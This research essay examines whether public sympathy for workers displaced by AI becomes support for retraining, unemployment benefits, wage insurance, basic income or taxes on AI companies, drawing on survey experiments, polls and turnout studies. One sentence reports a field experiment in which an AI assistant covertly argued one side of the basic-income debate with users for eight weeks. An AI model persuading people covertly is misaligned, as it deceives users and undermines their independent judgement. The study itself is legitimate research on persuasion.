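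The experiment also shows that the correlation between workers' perceived risk of job loss and the tax they prefer can be misleading. In the control group, workers who saw no risk favoured an average income tax below 15 per cent, while workers who were certain of losing their jobs favoured about 33 per cent, a difference of at least 18 points. If fear alone caused the difference, and people fully believed the numbers they read, news that raised a worker's perceived risk by 50 to 100 points should have raised the preferred tax by about 9 to 18 points, but the increase was 4 points. Either people only partly believed the number, or frightened workers also favour higher taxes for other reasons, such as having lower incomes.

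A video may be more convincing than a statistic. In an unpublished 2025 paper, *What If You See It?*, Massimo Anelli and three co-authors showed workers a video of a large language model doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the video affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution. Workers who watch a machine do their job may well think first of stopping it, and only later of how they would support themselves.

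Using the technology had almost the opposite effect. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those who used it were no more afraid for their own jobs, liked AI better and were less inclined to want government limits on it. Yet they supported more generous social policy and placed themselves further to the left.

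Haslberger and colleagues think the users expected to benefit but saw that others would suffer through no fault of their own. If so, this is the clearest case in which contact with AI made people more sympathetic to those it displaces. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They had predicted that users would become more afraid of AI and more hostile to it, and that fear would raise their support for social policy. Users may also have concluded that AI will make the country richer and able to afford more generosity, a view that doesn't require particular concern for displaced workers.

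The difference between watching AI and using it could come from control. In a video, the machine does the job without the worker. A person who uses ChatGPT to improve an email decides what to ask and what to keep, and may conclude that AI needs someone like her. The two studies also differ in their samples and in the policies they asked about, so an experiment that randomly assigned workers from a single sample to watch or use AI would provide better evidence.

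### Good news about jobs

Reassurance might lower demand for help, just as alarm sometimes raises it. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany in February and March 2019. One group read that digital technologies do not necessarily reduce employment, because they can make firms more competitive, and that a study had found no overall loss of working hours from robots. This lowered concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. Another group read that the technologies shift work from less to more qualified people, which had little effect on their views. About 90 per cent of respondents already expected unequal effects, so this information was new to few of them.

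The reassuring message's effect on support for government intervention depended on how people already felt about technology. Support fell among optimists, rose somewhat among neutral people, and did not change among pessimists, even though the pessimists were the ones whose concern about unemployment had fallen.

This makes it hard to predict policy views from beliefs. The optimists mostly became less worried about their own prospects and about inequality, and may have seen less reason for the state to step in. Pessimists may have accepted that total employment will hold up but still thought that people going through the change need help. Ruth, for example, needs support whether or not a firm in another city is hiring data engineers.

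### Why policy preferences move less than beliefs

One possible reason is that support for help is already too high to rise much. Suppose a message wins over one in ten of the people who don't yet support a policy and loses no existing supporters. It would raise support by 6 points if 40 per cent already agree, by 3 points if 70 per cent do and by 1 point if 90 per cent do. In groups the size of Menon and Zhang's, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so only the 6-point rise would be distinguishable from chance, and barely.

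Retraining is popular almost everywhere, so some null results may reflect a ceiling, with little room for support to rise. That can't explain them all. In Battiston's control group, 64 per cent wanted intervention, and the pessimistic speech still added 6.7 points. Questions that ask for an amount have no such ceiling, and Golin and Rauh found that answers did change when workers named a tax rate or a monthly payment.

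People may also doubt that the government can help. Someone who learns that AI threatens millions of jobs can conclude both that the problem matters more and that politicians are less able to deal with it. If these reactions are about equally strong, support for a programme stays the same. There are signs of the second reaction. The message that AI replaces jobs reduced trust in democracy in the British and American experiments, and Golin and Rauh found that bad news made workers less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election. But those workers also wanted higher taxes and a larger basic income, so distrust did not stop them from wanting more from the government.

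The third explanation is that people think the threat is to somebody else. In 2019, more than half of Arntz and colleagues' respondents expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, but only about a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves within five years. The gap remained after ChatGPT's release. In Battiston's control group, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while Lin and Parker (2025) reported in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* that about a third of U.S. workers expected fewer opportunities for themselves. None of Battiston's speeches made people think their own jobs were at greater risk.

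Golin and Rauh's results support this explanation, since their personal message changed policy preferences. But Zhang had earlier told Americans about the risk to particular jobs and found no effect on their policy preferences. The studies may conflict because a risk figure is good news for some people and bad news for others, and their reactions can cancel out unless researchers know what each person expected beforehand. Other evidence suggests that people can change their policy preferences without fearing for their own jobs. British ChatGPT users became more supportive of social policy without such fear, and Jeffrey's respondents did so when they heard about injustice, not when they felt more vulnerable.

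The idea that people support aid as insurance matters for deservingness because people protecting themselves may not be judging whether displaced workers deserve help. If only people who feel threatened want more help for displaced workers, they are mainly looking after themselves. If people who feel safe also want it, they must be thinking about the workers or about what mass unemployment would do to their society.

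The treatments may also be too weak, since respondents read only a few paragraphs in a survey after years of experience and news. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again in December 2024 and January 2025 and found no remaining effect of the speeches on their policy preferences. With about 750 people in each group, though, they could have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points, and Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened between the two surveys. Attention also mattered, as the speeches' effects roughly doubled when they kept only respondents who had made few mistakes on the questions about the speech.

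Repeating a message doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI assistant covertly argued one side of the American debate about basic income for eight weeks. The result counts against the idea that people only need to hear a message more often, but people who resist or ignore an argument for a policy may still respond to repeated news of layoffs in their own town.

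Finally, researchers may be asking about the wrong policies. Arguments against a technology most naturally lead people to support limits on it, as happened when Anelli's workers saw a language model do their task. Haslberger and colleagues cite an experiment by Aina Gallego and her co-authors in which information about technological risks raised support for slowing the technology down but not for compensation. A survey that asks only about unemployment benefits would miss this shift.

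### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions, so an experiment could compare them. It would start with a story about a worker like Ruth and add one feature at a time, chosen at random:

| Explanation | Feature to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Support is near its ceiling | Ask for a monthly amount and state what it costs taxpayers | The amount rises although the share in favour doesn't |
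| People doubt the government | Describe a programme that got displaced workers into new jobs | Alarming news raises support only alongside the description |
| People feel safe | Give the risk for the reader's own occupation | Support rises among those whose risk is higher than they thought |
| The message is too weak | Repeat it each month, using new layoffs | The effect grows, and lasts after the messages stop |
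| The survey asks about the wrong policy | Offer both limits on AI and payments to workers | Support moves to limits but not to payments |

The researchers would need to measure beliefs before presenting the story, and ask separately about fault, blame and what Ruth deserves. Otherwise a rise in support could come from either sympathy or self-interest. Asking about a man who resigned from the same job would help distinguish the two, because a respondent who only wants insurance against AI has no reason to become more generous to him.

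Two new studies use parts of this design. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June 2026, assigns people to one of three videos and varies what they learn about capital. It asks separately about expectations for the labour market and for the respondent's own life, and about views on general redistribution and on AI regulation. The answers could show whether people feel safe themselves and whether they prefer regulation to payments.

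A Japanese study, *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, uses a long-running online panel with about 10,000 respondents in each round. Respondents first estimate how many of every 100 workers in Japan are in jobs highly exposed to AI. The researchers can then distinguish those who learn that exposure is higher than they thought from those who learn that it is lower. Because the question is about the whole country, it tests concern for others better than fear for oneself.

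Only four of the eight framing and exposure experiments on technology and jobs are about AI itself: Menon and Zhang's forecasts, Anelli's videos, the British test of ChatGPT, and the paired experiments on AI that replaces or creates jobs. Battiston's speeches, Golin and Rauh's risk figures and Arntz's messages combine AI with robots or digital technology, and Jeffrey's experiment concerned automation in general. At least six of the eight collected their data before 2025. By Challenger's count, American employers have attributed about 214,000 job cuts to AI but announced only about 17,000 of them before 2025, so most respondents were judging something they had heard predicted but had seldom seen.

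## Which kinds of help the public supports

Public support for helping displaced workers depends heavily on the kind of help a survey offers. The Spaniards who judged a firm that had dismissed nearly all its staff were much more in favor of training the workers than compensating them. Both questions concerned the same workers, so the workers' conduct can't explain the gap. In American polls about AI, support follows a similar order, with training and new jobs near the top and a basic income lower down.

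### Training, cash and the same worker

Suppose the government could spend $12,000 on a worker displaced by AI, either by paying for a year-long course or by sending her $1,000 a month for a year with no conditions. Someone who thinks she was not to blame for losing her job may still prefer the course.

The control criterion allows this because the neighbour can excuse the layoff, which Ruth could not prevent, without excusing a long absence from work, over which she has some influence. Reciprocity also favours the course. Ruth's nineteen years of work earn her some help of either kind, but van Oorschot's version of the criterion also counts people's probable future contributions, and a retrained Ruth seems likelier to pay taxes again. A course is also worth little to someone who doesn't want to work, while everyone can use $12,000. A neighbour who suspects that some claimants are idle can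 therefore support courses without having to identify those claimants.

Support for training isn't always generous, though. In the Danish surveys, compulsory job training was the strict option, and respondents were readiest to impose it on the young man. A course helps Ruth if it is voluntary, but it becomes a test if she loses her benefit by refusing. A poll question about "free training" doesn't specify what happens to people who refuse, so both lenient and strict respondents can agree with it.

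Some people may also favour training because they think workers are responsible for adapting. *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025) cites an analysis of nearly 200 policy documents from governments, international organisations and consulting firms. The documents overwhelmingly recommended new skills and included little on redistribution. The analysts called this a "skills bias" that makes individuals responsible for adjusting. Someone who wants a displaced worker retrained may therefore feel sorry for them, think they should have retrained years ago, or both.

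### Seventy-nine policies with arguments on both sides

The broadest American evidence on AI policies comes from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which promotes policies to spread the gains from AI, and the polling firm Blue Rose Research. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), published on 28 August, describes a national survey of 79 economic policies, from wage insurance and "data dividends" to a sovereign wealth fund. Respondents read a very short argument for and against each policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against.

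Sixty-one of the 79 policies had positive net support. Forty-eight had net support of at least 15 points, and the top dozen had at least 40, meaning at least 70 per cent supported them. Policies on the labour market and workforce development did significantly better than those in the other three categories (taxation, income support, and ownership and governance). CSAIP summarises the results as strong support for retraining, compensation for workers affected by AI automation, and a stronger safety net. It also found significant support for policies that hold AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause.

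The published counts allow a further comparison. When everyone must choose, a policy with positive net support also has a majority, so the 61 policies can be divided by how they mention AI:

| Wording of the policy | Policies tested | With a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions economic disruption from AI | 27 | 19 |
| Mentions AI but not disruption | 21 | 12 |
| Doesn't mention AI | 31 | 30 |

Almost every policy that didn't mention AI won a majority, compared with about two-thirds of those that did. This doesn't show that mentioning AI puts people off, because the policies without AI include general economic proposals that CSAIP added as a baseline, and people may have known them better. CSAIP notes that taxes and ownership schemes are the least familiar ways of dealing with AI. A fair test would vary only whether a policy's description mentions AI. Still, nothing in the counts suggests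 that naming AI as the cause makes help more popular, which fits the experiments on robots and offshoring.

Forcing a choice also makes majorities easier to reach. Suppose 40 per cent support a policy, 35 per cent oppose it and 25 per cent are unsure. If the unsure respondents must choose and split evenly, support rises to a 52.5 per cent majority, although net support is still 5 points. In a separate Blue Rose survey of March 2026, between 14 and 25 per cent chose "not sure" on questions about AI policy, so some of the narrower majorities probably depend on the forced-choice format.

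Small differences in rank mean little. If each of the 56,000 respondents had judged only one policy, each policy would have had about 700 answers and a margin of error of about 7 points on net support. A margin that wide can't separate a policy at +20 from one at +25, but it can't explain the lead of the top dozen either. The margin would be narrower if each person had judged more policies.

The survey is a harder test of support than most because it includes brief arguments against each policy, but these are milder than the arguments in a real campaign. CSAIP says that the results give only a first reading of how the policies compare, and that a popular policy isn't necessarily effective.

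### One tax, four uses

Other polls give figures for particular policies, though their questions differ. All the polls in this table are from the United States and are about AI.

| Policy | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Free training or education for all workers displaced by AI | Working Families Power | 84% |
| Tax on AI companies to fund training for displaced workers | Data for Progress | 74% |
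| Tax on AI companies to fund a job creation programme | Data for Progress | 74% |
| Tax on AI companies to fund more unemployment insurance | Data for Progress | 70% |
| Tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, to create an unemployment fund | Working Families Power | 69% |
| Tax on AI companies to fund a universal basic income | Data for Progress | 59% |

The four figures that Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, published in July 2026 are the most useful for comparing kinds of help, because the tax is the same in each and only its use changes. Support for unemployment insurance is 4 points lower than support for training, a gap that could be due to chance in a poll of ordinary size. Support for a basic income is another 11 points lower.

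Voters' support drops more between unemployment insurance and basic income than between training and unemployment insurance. Unemployment insurance pays cash to workers who lose their jobs, while basic income goes to everyone, including people who still have jobs. So these voters seem to accept cash for displaced workers nearly as readily as training for them, and to be less willing to support cash for everyone.

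The Working Families Power poll is harder to interpret. Common Dreams reports that the tax-funded unemployment fund was the poll's least popular idea, with 69 per cent support. Respondents who rejected it may have disliked the tax, the cash or both, and the training question did not include a tax. The survey's other proposal, rules to make companies share productivity gains through higher pay, stronger benefits and shorter hours, had 79 per cent support.

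The ranking changes again when people choose from a list. In June 2026, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults which ideas they would want policymakers to adopt, allowing more than one choice. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports that 39.9 per cent chose a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to all Americans, 37.3 per cent chose free retraining, and 36.3 per cent chose easier access to unemployment benefits. The three are roughly tied, given the margin of error of 3.1 points.

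The dividend, like a basic income, goes to everyone, yet it had at least as much support as retraining. One reason may be that the retraining was meant to help all workers use AI safely, not specifically those who had lost jobs. Another may be that the word "dividend" makes people think about who owns the gains rather than who deserves help, since shareholders don't have to be needy or hard-working to receive one. Verasight also found that nearly seven in ten Americans would require AI firms to transfer half of their stock to a public fund, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). Support was still 64 per cent when respondents learned that Senator Bernie Sanders backed the idea.

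The unemployment benefits option in Verasight's survey would also help young people who cannot find a first job, for example by dropping the requirement that claimants have worked and earned enough. By the reciprocity criterion, this should be unpopular because these claimants have contributed little, but it drew about as much support as retraining. However, the option also covered workers who lose a job, and some respondents may have chosen it to help them.

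### What the sponsors' wording favours

Most of these sponsors want the government to do more about AI and jobs. Working Families Power is a progressive group, and its poll covered only working-class voters. It asked about free training and a share of productivity gains without mentioning the cost of either. Data for Progress named AI companies as the payer, so respondents could support every programme without expecting to pay themselves. CSAIP presented counterarguments, but it also chose the 79 policies, and a list with more proposals to cut regulation might have produced a different picture of what Americans want.

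Groundwork Collaborative, another progressive organisation, commissioned Ipsos to survey 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who were working or marginally attached to the workforce. Ipsos used a panel recruited by probability sampling, which should represent the public better than a panel of volunteers. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* reports what workers expect, not which kinds of help they prefer. Fifty-one per cent thought that AI's benefits would go only or mostly to business owners and executives, and 6 per cent thought that workers would be the main beneficiaries. These answers support an argument for making companies pay, but they don't show how the money should be spent. Semafor reports that Groundwork's Alex Jacquez dismissed a basic income as the response, but this was his own conclusion.

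Blue Rose has drawn the fiercest criticism of any sponsor. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, calls a set of slides the firm published in March "a Democratic Party messaging document". It points to the last slide, which does identify the kind of message about AI that most increases support for Democrats, based on tests of more than a thousand videos. But a partisan purpose doesn't show how biased the answers to any one question are, so the questions need checking individually.

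In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 58 per cent thought the government's priority should be help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if it limits tech companies' profits. Only 20 per cent preferred incentives for tech companies to out-innovate the rest of the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". The question was lopsided because anyone choosing the second option had to accept that innovation eliminates jobs, while a supporter of innovation would probably say that it creates them as well.

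When asked how they would fund a programme to protect workers from job loss due to AI, 49 per cent of respondents chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, 27 per cent chose a tax on people with more than $50 million, and 25 per cent were unsure. A rise in ordinary taxes was not an option. Similar shares of Trump voters (50 per cent) and Harris voters (47 per cent) chose the AI tax, while 20 per cent of Trump voters and 33 per cent of Harris voters chose the wealth tax. Taxing those who gain from AI may therefore be less divisive than taxing wealth in general. Voters were further apart on whether tech companies should be financially responsible for the jobs AI eliminates, with 64 per cent of Harris voters and 46 per cent of Trump voters agreeing.

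If sponsors' wording inflates support for government action, it probably does so for most policies in a poll. The policies' ranking by support is therefore more reliable than the percentages, at least when one organisation asked about them in the same way.

### Guaranteed jobs and wage insurance

Blue Rose also asked 6,594 Americans in March 2026 which approach the government should prioritise to protect people from job losses due to AI:

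| Approach | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create good-paying jobs | 54% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Pay people income directly | 17% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Neither | 15% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| Not sure | 14% | 13% | 15% | 15% |

Of those who chose one of the first two options, 73 per cent of Harris voters and 80 per cent of Trump voters chose jobs. The two groups agree more about the form of help than about whether the government should step in. Research on the deservingness heuristic would predict this, because a job requires effort whatever the respondent's politics.

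The wording favors jobs, however, because the first option is "good-paying" work and the second is money to meet "basic needs". Most people would choose a good salary over bare subsistence for themselves, without thinking about who deserves what. The question also assumes that the government can make sure such jobs exist.

Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti, who worked on economic policy in the Biden White House, reports the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. More people preferred a jobs guarantee than a basic income with no tie to work, and respondents broadly agreed that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Middle-aged respondents were more evenly divided than the young or the old. People who voted for both Joe Biden and Kamala Harris leaned more towards a basic income.

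A job guarantee requires people to work in exchange for help. One campaign video in the Blue Rose slides promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, protects incomes up to $250,000, and adds, "As long as you're willing to work, your housing is protected." The need criterion gives little reason to protect someone used to earning $250,000 a year. The condition on willingness to work may make the promise easier to accept, though Blue Rose's results don't isolate the effect of that sentence.

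Wage insurance has a similar condition, since it pays only people who have found another job. Workers supported it in a poll by the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, and the Harris polling firm, according to Fortune (2026), which describes them as wanting help with the transition and "not a check to sit it out". That description contains a judgment about people who take the cheque, so it is weaker evidence about opinion than a neutral question would be. CSAIP also included wage insurance among its 79 policies.

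Wage insurance meets the effort criterion but can fail the need criterion. The scheme that would pay Ruth $8,000 a year, half her drop in pay, would give $25,000 to a developer whose salary fell from $150,000 to $100,000, though he would still earn more than twice her $44,000. People who focus on how much income someone has lost may accept this, but those who focus on who is poorest probably won't. A cap on payments would bring the two groups closer, but we can't tell from support in principle where they would want it set.

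Support can also depend on who delivers the help. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes letting workers who lose their jobs choose between the state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or similar organisation. The union fund would pay benefits, help with the job search and arrange retraining, financed by payroll contributions and federal subsidies. Polling by CSAIP and Blue Rose found that at least half of voters supported the idea after reading arguments on both sides, compared with 70 per cent or more for CSAIP's most popular policies. Benefits and retraining are otherwise popular, so some voters who don't support the proposal may be judging unions rather than the unemployed.

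### What people at risk want for themselves

Academic surveys separate people who might need the help from people who are judging others, and in these surveys support for training looks less secure. Busemeyer, Stutzmann and Tober surveyed 19,800 people aged 18 to 65 in Germany, Japan, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United States in the summer of 2022 for *Digitalization and the green transition*. Some respondents considered job risks from digitalisation, which included AI, and others considered risks from the move to a carbon-neutral economy. Perceived risk differed between the two, but respondents wanted much the same policies for both.

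How much risk people saw for themselves made more difference. Those who felt more at risk were more supportive of compensation, such as generous benefits, and less supportive of social investment, such as training and education. When a vignette experiment in a second study pushed respondents to set priorities, support for social investment fell relative to support for compensation, and not only among the most worried. Busemeyer and his co-authors conclude that support for training may be more fragile than researchers have assumed.

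A worker who expects to lose her job has reasons to prefer money to training. Her rent is due now, a course helps only if someone hires her afterwards, and if she is 52, she has fewer years than a 25-year-old to benefit from it. A neighbour with a secure job may support training without facing any of these problems. If so, the 84 per cent who support free training for displaced workers include many who would prefer something else if they were displaced.

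By contrast, Churchill and colleagues review research in which people at greater risk from automation were more supportive of education, retraining and vocational courses. Their review and the one by Busemeyer and colleagues cite the same 2022 study, by Marius Busemeyer and Alexander Sahm, for opposite conclusions. The conflict may come partly from the kind of training, since someone may want more vocational courses but less spending on universities. The way researchers ask may also matter. A worker who fears automation can want more training than other people do when it costs nothing, and still put cash first when she has to rank the two.

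Churchill and colleagues' study of 1,035 Australians distinguishes three kinds of policy. Investment prepares workers through education and training. Compensation gives them money, through unemployment benefits or a basic income. Steering influences the pace and effects of technological change, for example with taxes on technology companies or limits on working hours. Every group favoured investment most. But people who expected technology to replace jobs also favoured a basic income and taxes on technology companies, while those who expected it to make workers' skills outdated particularly favoured the taxes.

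These questions asked what technology would do to work in general, not only to the respondent's own job, so the answers show how people's view of society relates to their policy preferences, but they don't prove that one causes the other. Investment may also be popular because it's what people hear about. The report from the Australian government's Jobs and Skills Summit in September 2022 concentrated on training and mentioned neither a basic income nor a tax on technology companies.

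Workers can also respond to the threat of automation by becoming stricter with the unemployed. *Automation and Public Support for Workfare* (Im and Komp-Leukkunen, 2021) used the European Social Survey to study routine workers, whose repetitive tasks are the easiest to automate. Workfare ties unemployment benefits to conditions, such as taking courses, searching for work or accepting a lower-paid job, and cuts or suspends the benefits of those who don't comply. Routine workers supported it, even though they would have reason to oppose it if they expected to need the benefits.

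Im and Komp-Leukkunen explain this by fear of losing status. Earlier studies of Switzerland, Germany and Britain found that most routine workers keep their jobs, and that such jobs disappear mainly because fewer new people enter them. Those who remain see their work lose prestige. They may then try to distance themselves from people ranked lower, for example by insisting that the unemployed don't work as hard as they do. The two schedulers whom Ruth's employer kept could react this way and favour strict conditions for her, because accepting that she was merely unlucky would mean that they could be next.

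The survey data link routine work to support for conditions on benefits, but the reasons are less clear. Routine workers might also support conditions because they pay for benefits out of modest wages, or because they know someone they think abuses the system. When asked about "the unemployed", they may not be thinking of a colleague replaced by a machine.

Im and Komp-Leukkunen also found that routine workers supported workfare when unemployment was rising and opposed it when it was falling. Van Oorschot's comparison of 23 countries suggested the reverse for the public as a whole, since people distinguished less between needy groups where unemployment was higher. Both patterns could hold, because a country can have high unemployment that is falling, and because routine workers may not respond as others do. Still, the finding about routine workers makes it less certain that mass layoffs will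 increase sympathy. Many people may become kinder to workers displaced by AI while those closest to losing their own jobs become harsher.

### Why a basic income trails

In the Data for Progress poll, a majority supported a basic income, but the other three programmes had more support. This may be because voters think people who don't work deserve less. There is some evidence for this explanation. A basic income is the only one of the four that pays people who make no effort and have suffered no loss, and Americans preferred guaranteed jobs to direct income whichever candidate they voted for.

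But people can oppose paying everyone without thinking Ruth undeserving. If an AI tax raised a hypothetical $100 billion a year, dividing it among roughly 270 million American adults would give each about $370, while dividing it among two million displaced workers would give each $50,000. Someone who thinks Ruth is very deserving has good reason to prefer the second plan. They would tell a pollster that they oppose a basic income, and the pollster would count them with people who think nobody deserves anything.

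Not everyone shares this concern about wasting money on people who aren't in need. In the eight-country survey of 2020, American and British respondents preferred payments for all citizens over payments for displaced workers only. The survey took place during the pandemic, when many governments were sending money to much of the population, which may have made universal payments seem more natural than they do now.

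People may also reject a basic income because they doubt that the country can afford it. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. A basic income still came last when Data for Progress named AI companies as the source of the money, which should ease this doubt. But respondents can reasonably suspect that a tax on one industry won't raise trillions, so doubts about affordability may still explain the result.

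A third reason is that people value work for more than its pay. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans in which 65 per cent rejected a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent were unsure. Teslo thinks people sense they would lose influence along with their jobs, because their labour gives them leverage. On that view, people might refuse a basic income even if they trusted everyone who received it, because they don't trust whoever would set future payments.

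Evidence on what people would do themselves is more mixed. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) studied 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, an AI developer. Only 26 per cent of workers valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits. A third valued it mainly for its own sake, 23 per cent for the company of others and 17 per cent for status. These shares were similar across income levels and between office and manual workers.

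A majority would leave their job if they could have their current salary as a guaranteed income. One worker in five would stay even if the guaranteed income were 120 per cent of their salary. So most people like their work, but would give it up for enough money. This weakens the idea that people resist a basic income only because they value the dignity of work. They may think that others need a job more than they do, or they may be willing to leave their own job but dislike a society in which nobody has one.

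The amount matters too. Workers motivated mainly by pay typically wanted about 70 per cent of their salary to leave their jobs, and those who valued the work itself wanted about 80 per cent. A basic income of $1,000 a month would have replaced only 20 per cent of Ruth's $60,000 salary. She could reject it as a response to AI because it is too small, and still think that she and everyone else in her position deserve much more.

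Jacobs also asked what people would do with their time if they could no longer do their job but still received the income. Of those who worked mainly for pay, 79 per cent would choose leisure or travel, while 57 per cent of those who valued the work itself would volunteer or care for others. People applying the reciprocity criterion could therefore disagree about a basic income, depending on whether they expect recipients to be idle like the first group or to keep contributing like the second.

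The Australian results are ambiguous in the same way. People who expected technology to replace jobs were more favourable to a basic income, perhaps because they thought workers who can't find a job aren't at fault, or because they wanted an income in case they lost their own job. Previous research summarised by Churchill and colleagues found that support for a basic income is more closely related to political ideology than to a person's own risk of losing a job to technology. That fits the Danish experiments, in which values mattered most when the recipient was hard to picture, because a basic income goes to everyone and respondents have no particular person to judge.

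## From sympathy to law

Before public sympathy can get Ruth, the laid-off scheduler, money or training, a majority has to support the help and enough people have to care about it when they vote. Then a party has to take up the cause, Congress has to pass and fund a programme, the rules have to cover her, and she has to apply. Majorities of Americans already support many kinds of help for workers displaced by AI, so the process is more likely to fail at one of the later steps.

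### A worry that neither party owns

Salience is how much an issue affects people's votes, and a popular policy can have low salience. Suppose 80 of every 100 voters want a programme for displaced workers, but only four of them would change their vote over it. Another ten oppose it because they would pay for it, and four of those would change their vote. A politician who sided with the 80 would gain no votes overall.

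Eight in ten American adults wanted the government to protect workers, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say so, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 people in late September. But respondents could call every goal important. About as many called keeping AI under human control important, and most said the same of the environment and the economy, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

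Job loss ranks lower when people have to name their main worry. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 21 per cent were most concerned about losing jobs as AI improves, 29 per cent about higher electricity costs and 24 per cent about blackouts. Electricity costs may worry more people because they already pay a bill every month, while most people who fear for their jobs still have them.

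Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, a gap well within the poll's margin of error, while 39 per cent trusted neither. An earlier NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted in February and March 2026, found similar distrust of both parties (The Washington Times, 2026).

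This distrust may give a party an opening, depending on why people feel it. If people trust neither party because neither has a plan they know of, the first to offer a convincing one could win votes. If they doubt that any politician will keep a promise about AI, a plan won't win many. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht leans towards the first view. He thinks almost any proposal that addresses the worry about jobs and suits a party's politics could win a lasting place in its platform. Without good proposals, he argues, politicians will either lose interest or adopt something that sounds good but doesn't work, and he expects the second.

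Voters in the two parties also agree less than the eight-in-ten figure suggests. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats but only 54 per cent of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, and Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China. A Democrat who wants to protect workers may mean limiting automation, while a Republican may mean tariffs or less immigration. Campaigns can leave that open. Brookings points out that platforms are often only sketches, while governing takes detailed proposals and a lot of persuasion.

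### Robots, imports and who turns up to vote

There is evidence that automation makes people less likely to vote, which weakens one way displaced workers could get politicians' attention. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compared American counties that were more and less exposed to industrial robots and to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2016. Both reduced incomes by similar amounts. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure cut yearly household income per adult by $571 for robots and $762 for imports.

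One more robot per thousand workers meant about 13 fewer voters per thousand workers, or 13 per robot. The country added about 80,000 robots in each eight-year period, which implies about a million fewer voters each time. Earlier research had found that each added robot eliminated about six jobs, so more people stopped voting than lost work. Imports had no detectable effect on turnout in presidential elections and may have raised it slightly in House elections.

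Places that buy robots may differ in other ways that could reduce voting, such as having weakening unions. To account for this, the researchers predicted American robot use from how fast the same industries had adopted robots in five European countries. That removes local causes such as weak unions, but it can't rule out that robot-heavy industries were in places where voting would have fallen anyway.

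To find out why the two shocks differed, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 835 Americans in early 2021. Each person read a mock news story that gave one of three reasons for layoffs at a factory.

| Reason in the story | Layoffs were inevitable | Federal government could have prevented them | Government should do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 49.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Competition from China and other countries | 30.3% | 21% | 5% |
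| Restructuring | 36.8% | 3% | 11% |

Readers thought that automation and foreign competition harmed the workers equally, and over 90 per cent wanted the government to respond in both cases. But far fewer thought Washington could have prevented the layoffs when machines were the cause. Chugunova and colleagues conclude that people displaced by machines see less point in voting, since it matters less who wins if no government can prevent the layoffs.

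The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it didn't measure whether the stories changed anyone's intention to vote. Readers of all three stories agreed strongly that voting was important (about 6.3 on a seven-point scale). The sample came from an online panel, with an average age of 36 and more men than women. The beliefs differ in the right direction to explain the missing voters, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a factory closure may also break up the union that used to get people to the polls.

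Politicians seem to have made things worse. During presidential campaigns, parties ran fewer and cheaper television advertisements in places that robots had affected. These advertisements were more likely to link jobs to trade, and less likely to mention social security or to discuss jobs without mentioning trade. This resembles the pattern Wu found among workers at risk from machines, who turned against foreigners. If workers stop voting because they expect nothing, and parties then put less effort into them, no organised group backs the sympathy that others feel for them.

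AI may play out differently because the people it threatens include many office workers with degrees, who tend to vote more than factory workers do, and because AI companies give them a visible opponent. But there is already fatalism about AI. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own, and who said there was nothing he could do to control it. In the British and American experiments, people who read that AI replaces jobs became less willing to engage politically, which suggests a similar fatalism.

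### Promises made before the layoffs

Even a party that takes up the cause may not follow through. Suppose a new technology will bring firms $10 billion a year and cost workers $2 billion, and the workers have enough votes to block it. The government promises them the $2 billion, so they agree. Once the firms have the technology, the government no longer needs the workers' consent, and the firms would rather keep the money. The firms' gains would still cover the payment, but nobody with power benefits from making it.

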